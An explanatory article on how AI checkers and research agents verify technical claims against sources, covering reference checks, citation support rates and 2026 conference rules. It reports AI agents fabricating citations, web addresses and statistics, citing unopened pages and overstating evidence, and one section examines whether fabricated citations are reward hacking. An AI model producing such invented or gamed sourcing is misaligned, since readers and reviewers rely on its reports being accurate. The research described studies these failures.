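# How reliably AI systems verify technical claims against primary sources

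## What is checked, and against what

Technical writing contains many claims that can be checked, such as a number that a report cites from a paper or the default settings that a manual lists for a program. Checking a claim means looking at whatever it is based on, which is slow, and people increasingly use AI systems to do it. The system is usually a large language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text, which can read and write prose and code) or an agent, meaning a model with tools for searching the web, opening files or running programs. A model or agent that gives a verdict on a claim is a *checker*.

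A verdict's reliability depends a good deal on what the checker examined. A manual can differ from the program it describes, and a checker that reads only the manual cannot detect the difference. It is also unclear how much a second checker's agreement adds, or whether a checker told to refute a claim finds errors that an ordinary reading misses. Most published measurements come from models older than the strongest ones of December 2026, so a figure is hard to interpret without the model and the date.

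### Claims, documentation and primary records

A *claim* is a statement specific enough that someone can find it true or false by looking at something. For example, "The client retries failed requests three times by default" is a claim about a client, which is software that sends requests to a server. "The client is robust" is not a claim unless someone defines "robust".

*Documentation* is text that describes a system or a result, such as a manual, a README file (the introduction that comes with a software project), a paper, an abstract or a code comment. The *primary record* is the thing a claim is about, or its most direct trace, such as the code, the data, the log or the original text. A *new run* means executing the code or repeating the analysis.

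Whether a document is a primary source depends on the claim being checked. A memoir is a primary source for its author's life but a secondary one for the society around the author. Similarly, a software manual is the primary source for the claim that the manual specifies three retries, but the code is the primary source for the claim that the software retries three times. A checker that finds the number three in the manual can mark both claims "verified", although it has checked only the first against its primary source.

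A source *supports* a claim when, read in context, it gives sufficient reason to accept the claim as worded. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposes a test for a closely related idea, attribution, which is to put "according to" and the source in front of a sentence and ask whether an ordinary listener would agree. Many sentences can be understood only in context. One of the paper's examples is "he was 25 years old", from a conversation about George Harrison, which the listener first has to fill out to "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released". The sentence then passes the test against a passage that gives Harrison's birth date and the album's release date, even though the passage doesn't state his age. The paper deliberately leaves the quality of the source out of the definition,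 so a sentence can pass even when the source is wrong.

### Four levels of evidence

An invented example illustrates the levels. A report contains the claim that a software client retries failed requests three times by default. The manual gives the same number, but the number in the source code is five, and the configuration file that ships with the client turns retries off.

The weakest evidence is a summary of a document, such as an abstract, a search snippet or a model's digest of a page. A summary can expose gross errors, such as a citation to a paper on another subject or a claim that reverses the main finding, but it can also introduce errors of its own. Soldani (2026) recorded two cases in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, a guide to Anthropic's coding agent. One automated summary listed three real features of the product as non-existent. Another credited one agency with a security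 guideline that two national agencies had published with seventeen international partners. Soldani caught both errors by reading the original pages. The handbook had one author and no independent reviewer, so the cases illustrate the kind of error a summary can introduce but can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

A checker that can read the whole document can catch a miscopied number, a dropped qualification or a finding that the summary left out. In the retry example it finds nothing wrong, because the report copied the manual faithfully. At this level, a checker can detect an error in the manual only if another document conflicts with it. Soldani, for example, fetched a documentation page and a set of release notes on the same day and found that they gave different accounts of how one scheduling feature ends.

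Checking against the code or the data is the first level of checking that can reveal that documentation is out of date or was never true. Baek, Krampf and Pradel (2026), in *READU*, treat errors in software documentation as contradictions with another source of truth, inside or outside the project. In the Linux kernel, they found a how-to page that still described a field called `mmap` after a programmer had renamed it `mmap_prepare`. A reader would have to open the code to notice the error. *DocPrism* (2025) describes a function in pandas, a Python library for data analysis, that is documented as storing a "True" for each successful use of a certain accelerator. The function only sets a mode and empties a list. The paper calls this an over-promise, meaning that the documentation describes a feature that doesn't exist. In the retry example, the five appears at this level, as does the configuration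 file if the checker opens it.

Running a program can show things that reading has not settled, such as how several settings combine, how a default differs between machines, and what the program accepts without documenting it. Soldani found two cases in which Claude Code accepted a value missing from its own list of accepted values, and sensibly concluded that a value's absence from a help text is no evidence that the program refuses it. The handbook's first edition also contained an error that running Git would have exposed. It printed a file meant to keep passwords out of Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code. Each line looked reasonable and ended with a comment, but Git recognises comments only at the start of a line. It therefore treated each entire line as a pattern, none of the patterns matched anything, and the file gave no protection. One Git command reveals this. For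 the retry client, the equivalent test would be to make a request fail and count the attempts, since the outcome depends on which setting takes precedence.

Running something doesn't settle every claim, though. A run covers one configuration on one day, and it can't check a claim about what the manual promises. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, rank checks on AI-produced research on eight levels, with formal mathematical proof at the top, executable tests just below it, citation checking in the middle and a model's own opinion at the bottom. They put execution above citation because execution tests the claim itself, while a citation check tests only its apparent source. A wrong mechanism can still produce a good test result. If an equation predicts new data, its predictions have been tested, but the claim that it is the true physical law has not. Each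 claim therefore has to be rated separately. Ding and colleagues see a recurring failure in which the best-checked part of a piece of work makes the parts beside it seem more credible.

### How deep research agents and checkers work

Many of the reports that now need checking come from *deep research agents*, AI agents that search many sources and write a report with citations. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) describes the common design as a loop in which the agent plans its queries, retrieves and reads sources, and updates its notes, repeating these steps until it has enough to write. The tools can be simple. In *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026), the agent has a search tool that returns titles, URLs and snippets, a fetch tool that returns the full page, and a way to stop.

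That design lets an agent cite a page without fetching it. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) measured how often two current models opened the documents they cited across 65 research questions. GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of them, and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. Luna worked almost entirely from snippets with a median length of 585 characters. Most of these citations therefore rest on the weakest level of evidence, whatever the linked page contains.

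A checker starts with the finished claim and works back to the evidence. In its simplest form, it receives a claim and a source and compares them part by part. In an example from *SEVA* (2026), the claim is that a study involved 500 participants from 12 countries, but the source has 500 volunteers from 8 nations. The checker matches participants with volunteers, finds that 12 and 8 don't match, and returns "Not Attributable" with a suggested correction.

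Checking a claim against code takes more searching. The checker in *Dude* (2026) takes a claim from a research paper, searches the accompanying code for the part it likely refers to, and then follows function calls, configuration and dependencies from there. It labels the claim matched, partial, mismatch or unfound. The checker in *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), built for research reports, reads the whole report to learn what the claim means, then searches for relevant documents and summarises them. It then queries each document with follow-up questions, because the summaries may have left out the deciding detail. If the evidence is still insufficient and the budget allows, it searches again.

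The meaning of a verdict label depends on which labels are available and which claims were checked. Huang and colleagues use "supported", "inconclusive" and "contradictory", and a whole sentence takes the worse label if any part of it fails. A checker with only two labels has to give the same label to a claim that the source contradicts and a claim that the source never mentions. The automatic checker in *When CONTRIBUTING Files Fall Short* (2026) tests eight types of claim in software projects' contributor guidelines, such as whether a named file path exists. It labels a passage "supported" when the claims of those types hold up, even though the other sentences in the passage may not have been checked.

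### Four questions inside the word "verified"

When someone marks a claim "verified", they may have checked any of four things, and confirming one does not confirm the next.

**Does the source exist?** Language models sometimes produce web addresses that lead nowhere. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) look up each dead address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. They call the address stale if the archive has a copy, which shows that the page once existed, and hallucinated if it has none, though they note that the archive is incomplete. Soldani found that 105 of the handbook's 107 web addresses still resolved, but did not count that as evidence about their content, since a page can stay up after its text has changed.

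**Does the source support the claim?** *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) puts citations through three tests of increasing difficulty: whether the link works, whether the page is on the right topic, and whether the page supports the specific facts in the sentence. In the third test, a sentence scores 1 if the cited page supports it and 0 if the page contradicts it, omits it or leaves it uncertain. The paper calls this score "factual accuracy", which is misleading because a false number copied correctly from an inaccurate page scores 1.

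**Is the source right?** The retry report passes the previous two questions but fails this one. The manual exists and supports the claim, but the code has a different number. In the sciences, the problem is often subtler than a plain mistake. Huang and colleagues distinguish support by a text from support by scientific consensus, because a cited paper may be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked. Soldani confirmed the identifier of an engineering standard but missed that a newer edition had replaced it. Deep research agents face the same problem on a larger scale. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) found that misleading material among the sources leads them to false conclusions. This could happen even if every citation to that material were faithful.

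**Is the claim complete enough not to mislead?** Singha Roy and colleagues study what they call smoothing, in which an agent draws a conclusion from several sources that is stronger or broader than their combined evidence supports. In their main example, an agent concluded that image generators based on image tokens looked more promising than those built around Stable Diffusion. It cited the paper on Emu3, a token-based model that beats a Stable Diffusion model in human ratings, but a table in the same paper shows Emu3 scoring lower on another test. A checker that looks only for supporting evidence would find the human ratings and accept the claim.

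To measure smoothing, they had one agent collect evidence for each claim and another collect evidence that limits or contradicts it. A model then scored the fit from 1 to 5, with 3 or higher counted as materially misleading. Across seven systems and four sets of questions, about 22% to 93% of claims scored 3 or higher. These figures depend on the model's judgement, and a person who independently scored a sample of claims agreed with 62% of the scores of 3 or higher. Even allowing for that disagreement, the problem is common enough that finding support for a claim isn't sufficient to show that it represents the evidence fairly.

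### Counting what a checker catches

Describing how well a checker performs requires at least two numbers. Suppose a report contains 100 claims, 10 of them false.

| | Checker flags the claim | Checker passes the claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| True claims | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

The *catch rate*, which many papers call recall, is the share of false claims that the checker flags, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of true claims that it wrongly flags, 9 out of 90, or 10%. The *base rate* is the share of all claims that are false, 10 out of 100, or 10%. All three matter to anyone reading the output. The first two rates look respectable here, yet 9 of the checker's 17 flags fall on true claims, because there were 90 true claims and only 10 false ones.

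Another common measure is *precision*, the share of flags that are correct, here 8 out of 17. It is much easier to obtain than a catch rate, because a person only has to review what the checker flagged, while a catch rate also requires a count of the errors the checker missed. Baek and colleagues ran their documentation checker on 6,000 recorded changes to six software projects and found that 75% of its alerts were correct. They gave no catch rate, because nobody had a complete list of the documentation errors those changes had introduced.

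## Extracting the claims and confirming that the sources exist

A checker works from a list of claims, so it cannot catch an error in a claim that was left off. Making the list can be difficult because one sentence may contain several claims and the next may rely on a citation two paragraphs back. Once the claims are listed, the easiest thing to check about each one is whether its source exists.

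### Splitting a sentence

Suppose a report says, "On read requests, the client retries three times, waits one second between attempts and logs every failure." The code shows that on read requests the client does retry three times and log every failure, but it waits two seconds between attempts. On write requests, it logs nothing. One of the sentence's three parts is false, and the score depends on how the checker divides the sentence.

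| How the checker divides the sentence | Supported claims |
|---|---|
| Keeps it whole | 0 of 1 |
| Splits it in three and repeats "on read requests" in each part | 2 of 3 |
| Splits it in three and leaves "on read requests" in the first part only | 1 of 3 |

In the last row, the splitting created a false alarm. "The client logs every failure" is false because the client doesn't log failed writes, but the report claimed only that it logs every failed read. Losing a word can also hide an error. If a report claims that a program "always" encrypts its files and the extracted claim omits "always", a source that describes encryption as optional may seem to support the claim.

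Scores aren't comparable when they come from different ways of splitting text into claims. If ten sentences have three parts each and three of the thirty parts are false, 90% of the parts are supported. The share of sentences supported is also 90% if all three errors fall in one sentence, but 70% if they fall in three. Whole-sentence scoring can also give a checker credit for flagging a sentence for the wrong reason, such as when it wrongly objects to the logging and accepts the false one-second wait.

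*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) keeps sentences whole because research agents usually attach citations to sentences, and it fails any sentence that has only partial support. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for deep research reports first released in December 2025, splits sentences into the smallest claims that can stand alone. Splitting is more useful to someone correcting the report because it shows which part is faulty, provided each part keeps its subject, qualifiers and date. But it loses the links between parts. Splitting "Sales fell because prices rose" into two facts, for example, leaves out the claim that one caused the other.

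Extraction also misses whole claims. Han and colleagues compared the claims that models extracted against a list made by human annotators. GPT-5-mini, in the inexpensive setting they adopted, found about 91% of the listed claims, and GPT-5.2 found 96% at roughly sixteen times the cost. If GPT-5-mini misses false claims as often as true ones, a checker that catches 90% of the false claims it receives catches only about 82% of those in the report.

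### Sentences without a citation

Writers don't repeat a citation after every sentence, so a checker that looks only at cited sentences skips a lot of text. Han and colleagues give the example of a cited claim that multi-junction solar cells exceeded 45% efficiency in laboratories, followed in the next sentence by an uncited claim that "this dramatic increase" came from layering semiconductor materials. A reader would assume that the same source covers both.

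DEER handles this by tracing back. A model identifies the earlier sentences on which a sentence depends, and the checker adds their citations to the sentence's own. If C(s) is the set of citations attached to sentence s, and s depends on earlier sentences r₁ and r₂, the set to check is

V(s) = C(s) ∪ C(r₁) ∪ C(r₂).

The inherited citations are only candidates, and the checker still has to find support for the claim in one of them. A wrong guess about which sentence depends on which can therefore cause a false alarm, but it shouldn't make the checker accept a false claim.

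DEER sorts claims into six types and checks three of them against sources: claims with their own citation, claims that depend on an earlier sentence in the same paragraph, and claims that depend on an earlier paragraph. The other types include remarks about the report's structure, but also claims for which the model can find no source. In the solar example, one such claim is that the new panels can withstand a Category 4 hurricane. DEER doesn't check this claim against a source, although it's probably the one a careful reader would most want checked. GPT-5-mini also made mistakes when separating checkable claims from the others, scoring 79 out of 100 on F1, which combines precision and recall. Such a checker should therefore list the unchecked claims separately, so that a person can pick out the risky ones.

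### Where an agent's mistakes enter

A deep research system often consists of several agents that pass text to one another. Searchers retrieve and condense pages, researchers write notes from that material, and an orchestrator assembles the report. Hirsch and colleagues (August 2026) tested three open-source systems on 20 research questions to find which agents introduce errors.

Their test compares each sentence with the inputs of the agent that wrote it. GPT-5 mini first looks for passages in those inputs that fully support the sentence. If it finds none, the sentence counts as a hallucination. If it finds support, it checks whether that support came from cited material, and then whether the agent carried the citations over. An agent can therefore report its input correctly but still make a citation mistake. Human annotators agreed with the automatic label on 76% of 50 sentences, so small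 differences between the figures below mean little.

| Agent | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher, extracts from one document | 3.8% | 6.4% | – |
| Searcher, summary of one document | – | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Searcher, summary of several documents | 62.0% | – | – |
| Researcher | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Reporter (writes chapters) | – | 61.6% | – |
| Orchestrator | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

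*Share of sampled sentences or extracts with a mistake*

Agents make few mistakes when they condense one document but many when they combine several. The error rate also depends on the model. TrajectoryKit runs on gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, and its orchestrator got almost everything wrong.

Hirsch and colleagues also traced errors in the finished reports to their origin. In AI-Q, about 31% of these errors were hallucinations and the rest were citation mistakes. The orchestrator accounted for 84.7% of them, even though the researcher had the higher error rate. This is partly because much of the researcher's text never reaches the report. The tracing method probably also raises the orchestrator's share, because it starts at the orchestrator and stops at the first mistake it finds. If a researcher invents a figure and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the method attributes the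 error to the orchestrator.

The obvious remedy is to give the orchestrator page extracts instead of the researchers' notes. In AI-Q, this raised the share of sentences with full citation support from 64.5% to 69.7%, and an instruction not to use uncited information had almost the same effect. With 50 questions and standard errors of three to four points, neither gain is certain. The error rates are a good reason for a checker to open the cited page rather than rely on an agent's notes about it.

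### Looking up the source

To check that a source exists, software first requests its link. A failed connection or an error code usually means that the link doesn't resolve, but a refusal can come from a working page, because many publishers block automated visitors. Rao and colleagues (April 2026) set aside addresses that returned the "forbidden" code (403). When they tried such pages in a real browser, 99.7% were live.

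In one study of ten models and agents, 5% to 18% of the web addresses didn't resolve. Between 3% and 13% also had no archived copy, and the study counted these as invented. Google's deep research agent, based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, had the highest rate of invented addresses at 13.3%, while OpenAI's agent had 3.5%. Pooled, the two agents invented 10.7% of their addresses, against 4.8% for eight models with ordinary search. But the Gemini agent supplied nearly three quarters of the two agents' addresses, so the comparison reflects that agent more than deep research in general.

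These errors take little work to remove. Rao and colleagues wrote an 83-line link checker and let three models use it while answering. Dead links in the final answers fell from between 4.9% and 16.0% to below 1%. The smaller GPT-5-nano called the same tool but kept proposing addresses the tool had flagged. The tool could not determine whether 10% to 20% of addresses worked, mostly because of paywalls and blocking. A browser check of a sample of these found that 89% were live or merely blocked.

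A working link may still lead to the wrong paper, and many references have no link. The next step is to look up the title, authors and year in an index of publications. Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, query two indexes, Crossref and Semantic Scholar, and score each candidate with

s = 0.60t + 0.20a + 0.15y + 0.05v,

where t is the similarity of the titles, a the overlap of the authors' surnames, y the agreement of the years and v the similarity of the venues, each from 0 to 1. A score of at least 0.85 means the work exists, a score below 0.60 means it is fabricated, and anything between is "unresolved".

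Under such a formula, a correct reference whose year is off by one scores 0.925 and passes. A real title with entirely wrong authors scores 0.80 and counts as unresolved. A reference with the right authors, year and venue passes if its title is at least 75% similar to the real one, so an altered title can go undetected. Zhao and colleagues checked 35 unresolved references by hand and found that 16 were fabricated and 4 were real, but they could not classify the other 15. The references came from older models working without search, but the result is a reason not to treat "unresolved" as "probably fine".

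### Typing error or invented work

When a reference doesn't match the index, *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) classifies the mismatch by which work the reference identifies. A reference to a real paper with the wrong year or venue is an ordinary error, because a reader can still find the paper. A reference that combines a real title with another paper's authors counts as fabricated, because no such work exists.

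*CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) matches titles more strictly. For papers, books and reports, its checker ignores differences in case, punctuation and hyphenation, but treats a single added, missing or replaced content word as a mismatch. This suits publications because they have fixed official titles, and it catches a common kind of invention in which a model replaces one technical term with a related one. The checker is more lenient with author names, since initials, "et al." and missing accents are normal.

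The same rule would reject many good references to web pages. A documentation page or code repository may have one title in the browser tab and another as its heading, and people often cite it by the project's name or a short description. For these sources, the checker accepts a title that appears as a heading or faithfully describes the resource. It does not accept another paper's reference list as proof that a work exists, because an invented reference can spread from one bibliography to the next.

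Some works, such as US court decisions, aren't in academic indexes, so a failed lookup can't show whether they are real. In an initial hand-checked sample of 50 citations, Naboulsi's index lookup agreed with the human label only 46% of the time, and adding a model with web search raised this to 96%. But a checker that approved everything would have scored 88%, because 88% of the citations were real. On a harder sample of 150, the combined system caught 78% of the fabricated citations, and 78% of the citations it flagged as fabricated really were. Its usual mistake was to call a real work fabricated.

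### How well reference checkers perform

Shi and colleagues (February 2026) tested checkers on two sets of references. One contains 2,500 references they deliberately altered and 3,586 correct ones. The other, taken from real manuscripts and bibliographic sites, has 467 faulty references and 2,889 correct ones. The table gives the catch rate followed by the false-alarm rate, computed from their counts.

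| Checker | Altered references | Real manuscripts |
|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit's own pipeline | 97% / 4% | 95% / 5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75% / 14% | 75% / 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99% / 94% | 75% / 26% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91% / 0% | 78% / 48% |
| GPTZero (commercial tool) | 72% / 17% | 72% / 47% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% / 11% | 18% / 11% |

For some checkers, Shi and colleagues' results don't support their argument that the altered references are a good stand-in for real ones. GPT-5.2 raised no false alarms in the first set but flagged almost half the correct references in the second. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged nearly everything in the first set and about a quarter of the correct references in the second. The statistical test behind their argument compared only how often GPTZero caught faulty references and did not measure false alarms. Anyone choosing a checker should test it on references like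 their own.

The pipeline did well on both sets, though its designers also defined what counted as a faulty reference. Even its 5% false-alarm rate is a problem when faulty references are rare. If 1% of 10,000 references were faulty, it would catch about 95 of the 100 faulty ones but also flag about 510 good ones, so only about one flag in six would be correct.

### Why models invent references

One explanation for invented references is that language models produce plausible text, and a plausible reference is easy to write. Naboulsi (November 2026) tested another explanation, *reward hacking*, in which a model scores well on a measure while doing worse at what it is meant to measure. People who rate answers during training may prefer those that look well sourced without checking the sources, which would teach a model to supply references whether or not the sources exist.

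Naboulsi registered the predictions in advance and put 900 questions on law, science and medicine to twelve versions of open models, none with search. Some were base models, which have only learned to predict text. The others had also been post-trained to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. With a neutral prompt, an estimated 34% of the post-trained models' answers contained a fabricated citation. The figure rose to 74% when the prompt asked for at least two citations. It was 45% when the prompt asked for an equally long answer without mentioning citations, so length explains only part of the rise. In base models, asking for citations lowered the rate from 9% to under 1%, but it raised the rate in a base model added later.

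Naboulsi also expected that, if rewards drive fabrication, post-training would increase it most on questions whose real sources are obscure, because the incentive to fabricate is strongest there. This prediction failed too, as the increase was no steeper on those questions. Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is possible but unproven, since models simply following a request for citations could produce the same pattern. Whatever the cause, asking these models for more sources made checking more necessary. Rao and colleagues likewise found no sign that systems with search became more reliable per link when they cited more.

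### Conference cases and the rules of 2026

Papers with invented references have passed peer review at the main conferences on machine learning and language technology. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined all papers from the language-technology conferences ACL, NAACL and EMNLP in 2024 and 2025. Nearly 300 contained at least one reference to a work that doesn't exist, and half of those papers appeared at EMNLP 2025, the most recent of these meetings. Jessica (2026), in the blog post *Machine learning research is not serious research*, reports that an outside analysis found at least 53 papers with an invented reference among those accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference.

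Computing education has far fewer cases, but the number is growing. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports 30 invented references in 14 papers. At SIGCSE TS, the one conference in the data with complete proceedings for both years, the count rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026. A cautious manual check confirmed only about one in fifteen of the 464 initial candidates.

Organisers have responded with penalties of varying severity:

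- ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, treats invented references as a violation of its code of ethics and rejects the paper without further review.
- NeurIPS (2026) makes authors responsible for verifying their citations, and the main handbook of NeurIPS (2026) allows it to revoke a paper's publication for ethics violations in general.
- ACL (2026) rejected over 100 papers it had already accepted. Software flagged suspect references in the final versions, and senior organisers confirmed by hand that the works didn't exist. A later update sent the affected papers to the normal resubmission process.
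- The preprint server arXiv bans authors for a year if a submission shows that they didn't check a model's output. FlowingData (2026) quotes the announcement by Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section. After the ban, as the librarian Tay explains, a peer-reviewed venue must accept a paper before its author can post it on the server.

In CERN Courier (2026), the server's scientific director puts the threshold at "incontrovertible evidence". A threshold this high protects authors from a checker's false alarms but lets doubtful cases go. Research-integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that anyone could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). ACL's procedure suggests that software can search everything while people examine only what it flags.

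### Mechanical checks first

Ordinary software can settle several of these questions exactly, such as whether a digital identifier resolves or whether a quoted sentence occurs in the cited document. It gives the same answer to the same input every time, and when it is wrong, someone can find the rule that failed. Using a model for these checks adds avoidable uncertainty. Shi and colleagues found that commercial models told to search the web didn't reliably do so. In Naboulsi's study, the share of citations that the model classified as fabricated rose from 37% to 49% partway through the run and stayed there, although the mix of citations had barely changed.

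It therefore makes sense to run the mechanical checks first and use a model only for questions they can't settle, such as whether two slightly different records describe the same work. Naboulsi did roughly this, sending the model only the citations that the index lookup hadn't confirmed. When the model classified one of these works as real, it was right in 43 of 45 hand-checked cases.

The least reliable citations were those the lookup had confirmed, which the model never saw. Only 12 of the 20 in the hand-checked sample were correct, and Naboulsi had to send 6,852 of the confirmed citations back for a second judgement. A loose matching rule at the first step produces errors that no later step checks for. Matching should be strict, a person should check a sample of the accepted references, and any reference that nobody can confirm should stay marked as unresolved.

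Even a perfect existence check misses some of the worst errors. Hirsch and colleagues repeatedly found precise but invented statistics in TrajectoryKit's reports, each attributed to a source that didn't contain it. When the source is real, its link works and its title, authors and year all match, so the only way to catch the error is to look for the statistic in the source.

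## Checking whether a source supports the claim

To find out whether a source supports a claim, a checker has to open the source, find the relevant passage and compare it with the claim. Deep research agents do much worse on this test than on the earlier ones. In studies from 2025 and 2026, most of their links worked and led to pages on the right subject, but the pages often didn't contain the facts attributed to them.

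### From the full text to a verdict

A checker needs the text of a source before it can judge whether the source supports a claim. *DEEPSCIVERIFY* (Sadeghi, Khajavi and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker for scientific papers that tries the identifiers in the citation, then searches publication indexes by title, and asks a model to search the web only if both fail. For 412 cited papers, it obtained 95% of the abstracts but only 81% of the full texts. When the text is missing, a checker should return "not enough material", however plausible the claim sounds.

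It then has to find the relevant passage, which may be a single sentence in forty pages. The checker in *DEEPSCIVERIFY* cuts the paper into chunks of 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and converts the claim and each chunk into vectors, lists of numbers that represent their meaning. If **c** is the vector for the claim and **p** the vector for a chunk, their similarity is

cos(**c**, **p**) = (**c** · **p**) / (‖**c**‖ ‖**p**‖).

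A model then reads the two chunks most similar to the claim. These chunks cover the same subject as the claim but may not show whether the source supports it. The method can miss a sentence about limitations, twenty pages later, that undermines the claim but has little in common with it.

The checker compares the claim's subject, number, unit, date, scope and qualifications with those in the source. Suppose a 2023 paper contains this passage: "On 40 servers running version 2.1, the new cache cut the median time for read requests from 200 to 150 milliseconds. We did not test write requests." A report could attribute the result to version 3.0, change 150 to 140, describe the 50-millisecond reduction as 50%, present the measurement as current, extend it to all requests, or omit the word "median". Each version would still closely resemble the source.

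| Claim in the report | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The new cache cut the median read time by a quarter on the 40 servers tested | Supported | 150 is a quarter less than 200 |
| The new cache cut the median time for reads and writes by a quarter | Partly supported | This holds for reads, but nobody tested writes |
| The new cache halved the median read time | Contradicted | Half of 200 is 100, not 150 |
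| The new cache uses less memory than the old one | Not enough material | The passage doesn't mention memory |

The last verdict is hard to use unless the checker also records what it read. If it read only this passage, the paper may discuss memory elsewhere. If it read the whole paper, the citation is wrong and the writer needs another source.

Ordinary software can do part of the comparison. *Auditing a superconducting database built by a large language model* (2026) describes a collection of values that a model extracted from papers on superconductors, materials that lose all electrical resistance when cold enough. Software checks that each number appears in the paper as the model gave it, apart from typographic variants, so "39 K" doesn't match "39.5 K". It also checks that the sentence containing the number names the material. The first check rejects more values than any other, mainly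 because most papers don't report most of the properties in the database. But a sentence can contain the right material and number and still be about a different quantity. Where the wording doesn't make clear what the number measures, the database keeps the model's judgement.

### What an excerpt or a summary leaves out

A search engine might show only the middle of the passage about the cache: "the new cache cut the median time for read requests from 200 to 150 milliseconds". From that excerpt, a checker could reject the claim that the cache halved the time, but couldn't catch a report that names the wrong version or see that nobody tested writes. A model's summary, such as "The new cache cuts response times by 25%", could do more harm because it would make the partly supported claim in the table look fully supported.

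An AI system that checks a claim against only an excerpt of the source may flag a true claim because the excerpt omits the evidence, or pass a false one because it omits a limitation. In the second case, nothing in the excerpt would prompt the system to look further.

Abstracts have the same problem in a milder form. Sadeghi and colleagues (May 2026) gave four models 565 claims from a dataset called SciTance, each with only an abstract, and asked whether the abstract supported the claim, contradicted it or left it open. GPT-5.4 was cautious and answered "not enough information" for 33% of the supported claims. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was less cautious and marked 34% of the open claims as supported. GPT-4, the oldest of the four, was the most even, with 74% to 86% right in each category. The three models other than GPT-5.4 got 83% to 90% of the contradicted claims right. All four models' scores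 on these claims probably overstate their ability to detect contradictions, because the dataset's makers had GPT-3.5 create the claims by negating true sentences, and a "not" is easier to spot than a dropped qualification.

Leaving a claim undecided does little harm if it then gets a closer reading. *DEEPSCIVERIFY* has GPT-5.4 check claims against abstracts and sends only those it can't decide, about a third, to a second model with passages from the full text. On 91 test claims, this gave 86.7% correct verdicts, against 82.2% for the best model working from abstracts alone, a gain of about four claims. The labels seem to describe what the abstract supports, so a checker that found the deciding fact deeper in the paper could be marked wrong. The claims that the abstract appears to settle never reach the full text, so if an abstract overstates the paper's findings, this checker will pass a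 claim that repeats the overstatement.

### Working links and missing facts

*When fluency outpaces provenance* (2026) describes SourceCheckup, an evaluation from before deep research agents became common. It tested whether the sources cited in models' medical answers supported the statements in them. Valid links didn't ensure that an answer was fully supported, even when the models retrieved documents before answering.

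Onweller and colleagues (May 2026) tested citations in reports by agents built on 14 models, using 130 research questions. Ordinary software split each report into sentences, matched them with their citations, and fetched every cited page. They then checked whether each link worked, whether the page was relevant to the topic, and whether it supported the facts stated. A model judged relevance and factual support, and was shown at most 5,000 characters of the page when judging relevance.

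| Model | Link works | Right topic | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Pixtral Large (open) | 100.0% | 64.9% | 51.4% |
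| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (open) | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |
| OSS-120B (open) | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

For the eleven proprietary models, more than 94% of links worked and more than 80% of pages were on topic, but only 39% to 77% supported the facts. The open models produced a cited report for 17% to 40% of the questions, so their scores come from a smaller and possibly easier set.

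These scores don't mean that 23% to 61% of the proprietary models' sentences were false, or even unsupported. The judge compared each sentence with one citation at a time, so a sentence whose two sources each support half of it would fail twice. The software also applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it. People often cite this way, but a writer may have meant the citation to cover only some of those sentences.

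Validation of the factual judge was also limited. Onweller and colleagues calibrated it by reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand, but they don't report how often the reviewer agreed with it.

### More searching, less support

In a second experiment, Onweller and colleagues varied the number of tool calls that two of the agents could make, from 2 to 150.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4, facts supported | Claude Opus 4.6, facts supported |
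|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The reported average fall of about 42% is in percentage points. GPT-5.4 lost 61.9 points and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 22.1, for a mean of 42.0. Relative to their starting scores, the models lost 79% and 28%, or 53% on average. Because the two results differ so much, their average isn't much use for predicting how a third model would do.

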